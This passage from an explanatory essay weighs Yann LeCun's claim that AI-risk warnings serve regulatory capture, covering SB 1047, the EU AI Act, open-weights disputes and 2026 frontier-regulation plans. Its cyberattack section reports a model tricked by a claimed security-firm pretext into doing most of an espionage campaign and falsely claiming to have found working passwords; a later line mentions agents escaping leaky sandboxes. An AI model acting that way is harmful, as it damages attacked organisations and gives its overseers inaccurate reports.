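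The main evidence against Google is the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 26 July 2023. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, called it perhaps the first true AI lobby. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), proposed no particular law. The founders would research safety, identify best practices and share what they knew with governments and others. Membership was open only to organisations that developed and deployed "frontier models" and showed a strong commitment to safety. The announcement defines frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model already on the market.

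A group of leading developers that identifies best practices can harm rivals without asking for a law, because legislators who need a standard may adopt the group's, which its members will already meet. But the Forum's membership criteria don't exclude companies for publishing their weights, and its announcement doesn't propose licensing. The Forum gave its members a way to shape regulation together. It would be evidence of capture only if a standard that came out of it put open developers at an unfair disadvantage.

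The heads of the largest technology companies mostly didn't spread the fear that was said to benefit them. By late 2024, Elon Musk was the only one who had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told the New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Partial exceptions included Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai, who told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

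This counts against Andrew Ng's claim that large technology companies were creating the fear. It counts less against LeCun's charge, because he had named the heads of three specialised AI developers. Still, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so if talk of extinction helped OpenAI's business, Nadella had a financial reason to join in.

### Anthropic and California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor eventually vetoed, is a better test than speeches because each company had to take a position on a binding law. Meta told State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI said that AI regulation was a matter for the federal government and that the bill created legal uncertainty, ThePrint reported. Its argument for federal regulation was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he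 had asked for a federal agency, but OpenAI, like Meta, opposed the strict rule that was actually on offer.

Anthropic, by contrast, first offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but it wasn't certain and still had concerns about some parts.

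Anthropic therefore comes closest of the three companies to LeCun's description. It leaned towards supporting a binding law that Meta, the leading developer of open models, opposed, and it bargained over the details, as Yandle's bootleggers would. But the law would have bound Anthropic too, and its support was late and lukewarm. A company that wanted the bill to shut out competitors would have had reason to support it earlier and more strongly.

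The scientists LeCun had accused of helping the lobbyists were much more enthusiastic. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expressed "strong support" for the bill in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They noted that it had no licensing regime and didn't require companies to get an agency's permission before training a model. In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers want the same law, but in California OpenAI and Google objected to the bill that Bengio and Hinton campaigned for. Of the three companies, only Anthropic took a position close to the scientists'.

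### What researchers found about industry influence

Two studies looked at the AI industry's influence more widely. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024, a few months after LeCun's post. They found experts through employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people of different backgrounds and ideologies. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with specialists at European and British think tanks. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

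| Channel of influence | Example from the interviews | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling lawmakers that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university labs and research centres | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of GPT-4 | 9 |
| Status | Politicians echoing admired chief executives | 7 |
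| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | A venture capital firm's pledge to fund like-minded candidates | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending an agency a flood of comments | 1 |

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet trying to create regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is a good objection for rival developers, since the cost of training already keeps most of them out. It is weaker for open models, because a company can build on Llama without paying for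 the training run. A rule against releasing such models would remove a free substitute, much as Stigler's butter producers wanted to get rid of margarine.

One former congressional staffer's view was closer to LeCun's. The staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing extra and force competitors to meet the same standard. Another expert believed some companies really did put public safety first.

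Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the rules are still under debate. They also admit that their sample wasn't random and covered only harmful corporate influence on US policy. The counts reflect the beliefs of informed people in 17 interviews, many of whom work for organisations that might be expected to worry about weak regulation. The study is therefore better evidence of where experts saw the danger than of the aims of the three executives LeCun accused.

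The second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, appeared at a computing conference in June 2026. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing" and hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They tested the list on 25 articles from a collection that experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three AI summits, including Bletchley, and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. The researchers counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 articles.

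They also recorded the arguments that people used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). They sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which consists of claims that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. If the industry had relied mainly on that argument, it should have appeared in reports from the weeks around Bletchley.

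The numbers should be read with caution, however. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. At first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and agreed on none in 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it. A reader who thinks of capture mainly as leniency might also fail to mark a request for strict licensing as capture.

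### Meta's own interest

The same question applies to Meta, LeCun's employer. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it few sales. It also put pressure on the prices that OpenAI and others could charge, and let outside developers improve Meta's technology for free. A law that stopped the release of large open models would have taken those advantages away, and Meta lobbied too, writing a letter against SB 1047. Some of the lobbying for open models was an attempt to weaken rules. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry efforts to stretch the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act.

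Wei and colleagues include LeCun in a list of apparently self-interested accusers, along with Andreessen and the Senate hearing at which Altman and Marcus testified. LeCun can hardly object, since he judged three competitors by what they stood to gain. But his accusation could still be true despite Meta's interest, as could warnings about extinction despite OpenAI's.

LeCun's defenders can reply that he held these views independently of his employer, and some evidence supports this. By his own account, Meta's leadership was convinced that an open release was worth the risk only after strong outside interest in the first Llama, so he wasn't simply repeating a policy handed down to him. He also openly criticized language models while Meta was spending heavily on them, which a company would not ask of a spokesman. And he had dismissed the danger long before Llama. Cade Metz writes in *Genius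 Makers* that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to support him. But LeCun already worked for Facebook then, and his opinion was already useful to the company. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by rushing into AI.

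## Were open models regulated out of existence, as LeCun predicted?

No, the United States, the European Union and California had not banned the release of open models by December 2026. This doesn't refute LeCun, because his prediction was conditional. He said a few companies would control AI if the warnings put an end to open research, which they haven't. But he also plainly expected frightened governments to turn against open models, and so far he has been wrong about that.

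### What the rules required

President Biden's executive order, signed the day after LeCun's post, applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of these models could still publish the weights, but they had to tell the government what they were training, who held the weights, how they protected them and what their safety tests had found.

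The order also required the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency reported that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act later. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July directed agencies to encourage open models.

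The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. After a dispute over foundation models in November 2023, legislators kept rules for these models but exempted open developers from some of the rules. Developers who publish a model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on it. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

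The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took almost four times that many. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. So the exemption helps small open developers but does little for the expensive, freely released models that LeCun was defending. Guidelines from the European Commission narrowed it further by excluding models whose licences restrict companies with very many users, as Llama's does.

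These duties cost money, but an open developer can meet most of them before release. The duty to keep a model secure makes little sense once anyone can download it, and under the EU's code of practice that duty ends when the weights become public.

California's SB 1047 would have been harder on open models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and required developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions derived from it caused catastrophic harm. If someone else spent less than $10 million modifying the model, the original developer stayed responsible for the result. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so Meta would have been responsible for versions it couldn't control. The bill didn't forbid open release, but it might have discouraged cautious companies from releasing models openly. Governor Newsom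 vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops developers' responsibility for modified versions of their models. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a safety report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which implies that developers may release weights.

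LeCun had objected to compute thresholds, and he was right that legislators would use them, since all four texts contain one. But the thresholds that took effect triggered reporting and testing requirements, and the one liability rule that might have deterred open release never became law.

### Open models in 2026

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 was roughly a generation behind OpenAI's best model. By July 2026 the gap was much smaller. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivalled the models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling.

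Western companies have also published model weights. Mistral became known for its open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI, one of the companies LeCun had accused, released two of its own, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

Meta, whose releases LeCun was defending in 2023, has become more guarded about open models. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that for safety reasons the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". No law had forced this on him. Open models that depend on a company's generosity can disappear even without regulation.

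Ownership of the best models is close to what LeCun feared. Three American West Coast companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the best closed models, and Chinese companies make the best open ones. Rules on open models can't have caused this, because there were hardly any. The main cause is the cost of computing, which would keep the number of serious competitors small under any law.

Open weights let start-ups use models they could never afford to train. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban on open-weights models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. His warning supports the second half of LeCun's argument, that a few companies would have far more power over everyone else if open models vanished.

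### The cyberattack report

LeCun renewed his charge in November 2025, shortly before he left Meta. Anthropic had published a report on what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

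Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote on X that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority immediately. LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also cited a similar accusation by David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic's strategy was "based on fear-mongering".

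The report was poor evidence for a campaign against open models, because the attackers had used a closed one. The model's safeguards had failed, which supports LeCun's view that closed companies aren't especially trustworthy guardians. But Anthropic noticed the attack and shut the accounts, and no developer could have done either if the group had run an open model on its own computers. That point doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures, which outsiders could not check.

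Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered LeCun directly, but Amodei addressed the substance of the charge eight months later, when a new Chinese model made a ban on some open models a real possibility.

### The fight over Kimi K3

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials considered ways to keep American companies from using such models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), they discussed procurement restrictions and security warnings, and the Commerce Department had already looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American users without a licence.

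On 24 July dozens of technology companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies LeCun had accused. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Amodei replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said protectionist bans wouldn't address his main fear, that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States. But he also wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open and closed, before release, and he noted that guardrails and monitoring are hard to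 apply to open ones. An open model could fail a test for that reason alone, so the tests he supports could keep some open models off the market even without a ban.

No ban followed. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of October, the Chinese developers of open-weight models had faced no Entity List action, though there were restrictions on government purchases. In September, the White House signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

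Chinese developers of open models face more danger from rules that don't mention openness. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips in November. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described both efforts as threats to methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

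Anthropic supports tighter chip controls and has added its own defences against distillation. If these measures succeed, the best open models may fall further behind, and Anthropic will lose some of its cheapest competition. Amodei's stated aim is to slow China, and the same controls would apply to Moonshot even if it kept its weights private. Still, these measures are better evidence than the cyberattack report of whether Anthropic backs rules that hurt open rivals.

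### Three plans for regulating the frontier

In the summer of 2026, each of the three executives LeCun had named published a plan for regulating the most capable models. By then the US government had already begun to intervene without such a plan. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. The toughest federal intervention of the period therefore applied to closed models.

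Amodei was first, publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He compared AI to aircraft and wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The proposal has no separate rule for open models, and two of its requirements fit them badly. Nobody can reverse the release of weights that people have already copied. Amodei also wanted developers to protect their weights, and his summary doesn't limit this to unreleased weights, whereas SB 53 does.

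Altman's plan, which he published in the Financial Times on 1 July, is the vaguest. He proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identified enforcement as the open question, since training in a data centre is harder to inspect than an aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the forum as a certifying body that would use access to models and markets as leverage. As reported, the plan doesn't set a rule for open developers, but good open models would weaken it, because a country that can download models almost as capable as those the forum offers has less reason to follow its rules.

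Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, gave open developers the most explicit place. He based his proposal on FINRA, the private body, funded by the financial industry, that polices American brokers under government supervision. An AI equivalent would have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board and get most of its funding from AI companies. Developers would at first submit frontier models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of deployment in the United States.

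The framework could cover open and closed models from any country but would exempt those below the frontier. The standards body would define the frontier by benchmark scores and update the definition regularly. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model slightly behind them might escape testing. If the body fixes the threshold at a dangerous level of ability, open models will reach it soon after closed ones do. Hassabis seems to want a fixed threshold, because he said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that dangerous cyber and biological capabilities could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He also expected developers to help fix critical flaws after release, but an open developer can do this only for users who choose to install the new version.

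Amodei went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He proposed risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) explains that companies would have to assess a frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and that the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

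This is R&D regulation, which LeCun had opposed from the start. A company training a frontier model that it planned to give away would need the same clearance as Anthropic. Amodei now prefers thresholds based on dangerous capabilities to limits on computation, which partly addresses LeCun's complaint about arbitrary numbers but not his objection to any regulation of research.

### The capture objection in 2026

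All three plans would require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to spend time and money, but Axios pointed out in *Behind the Curtain* that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

Sacks made the objection most forcefully, in August. He said Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. He wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that it would delay models while China went ahead. He believed Amodei saw frontier AI as "too powerful to distribute", while he himself saw it as "too powerful to centralize". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks also called the November plan regulatory capture.

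*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) sets out Amodei's answer to the August attack. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted developers with low revenue or low training costs. He argued that computing costs concentrated the industry anyway, and that open models were only a partial remedy because people need computing power to run them. He wanted rules that left room for open models but addressed their particular risks.

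Like the exemption Altman offered in 2023, these exemptions help start-ups that train small models, but not a company that spends as much as Anthropic on a model and then publishes it. Amodei's point about computing is true but does not fully support his argument. If the cost of chips already limits the industry to a few developers, a rule that removes an open developer does more damage than it would in a larger industry.

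The newsletter's author sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But AI models, unlike restaurants, can cost billions of dollars to develop, and developers of open models give them away.

Some people who want regulation also distrust those making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argued that Trump was foolish to reject regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. A Brookings article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, recommended including governments and civil society in the drafting. That would reduce the danger of capture while keeping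 the tests. Hassabis's board partly does this by including independent experts and open-source members.

LeCun no longer works for Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs, but he is just as suspicious of AI executives' motives. In May 2026, discussing predictions of mass unemployment, he said that AI chiefs had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*).

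In October, a few weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents of AI agents going astray on leaky sandboxes, the environments meant to isolate agents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). In 2023 LeCun had vouched only for Hassabis's sincerity, but he now seems to accept Amodei's too, since calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings.
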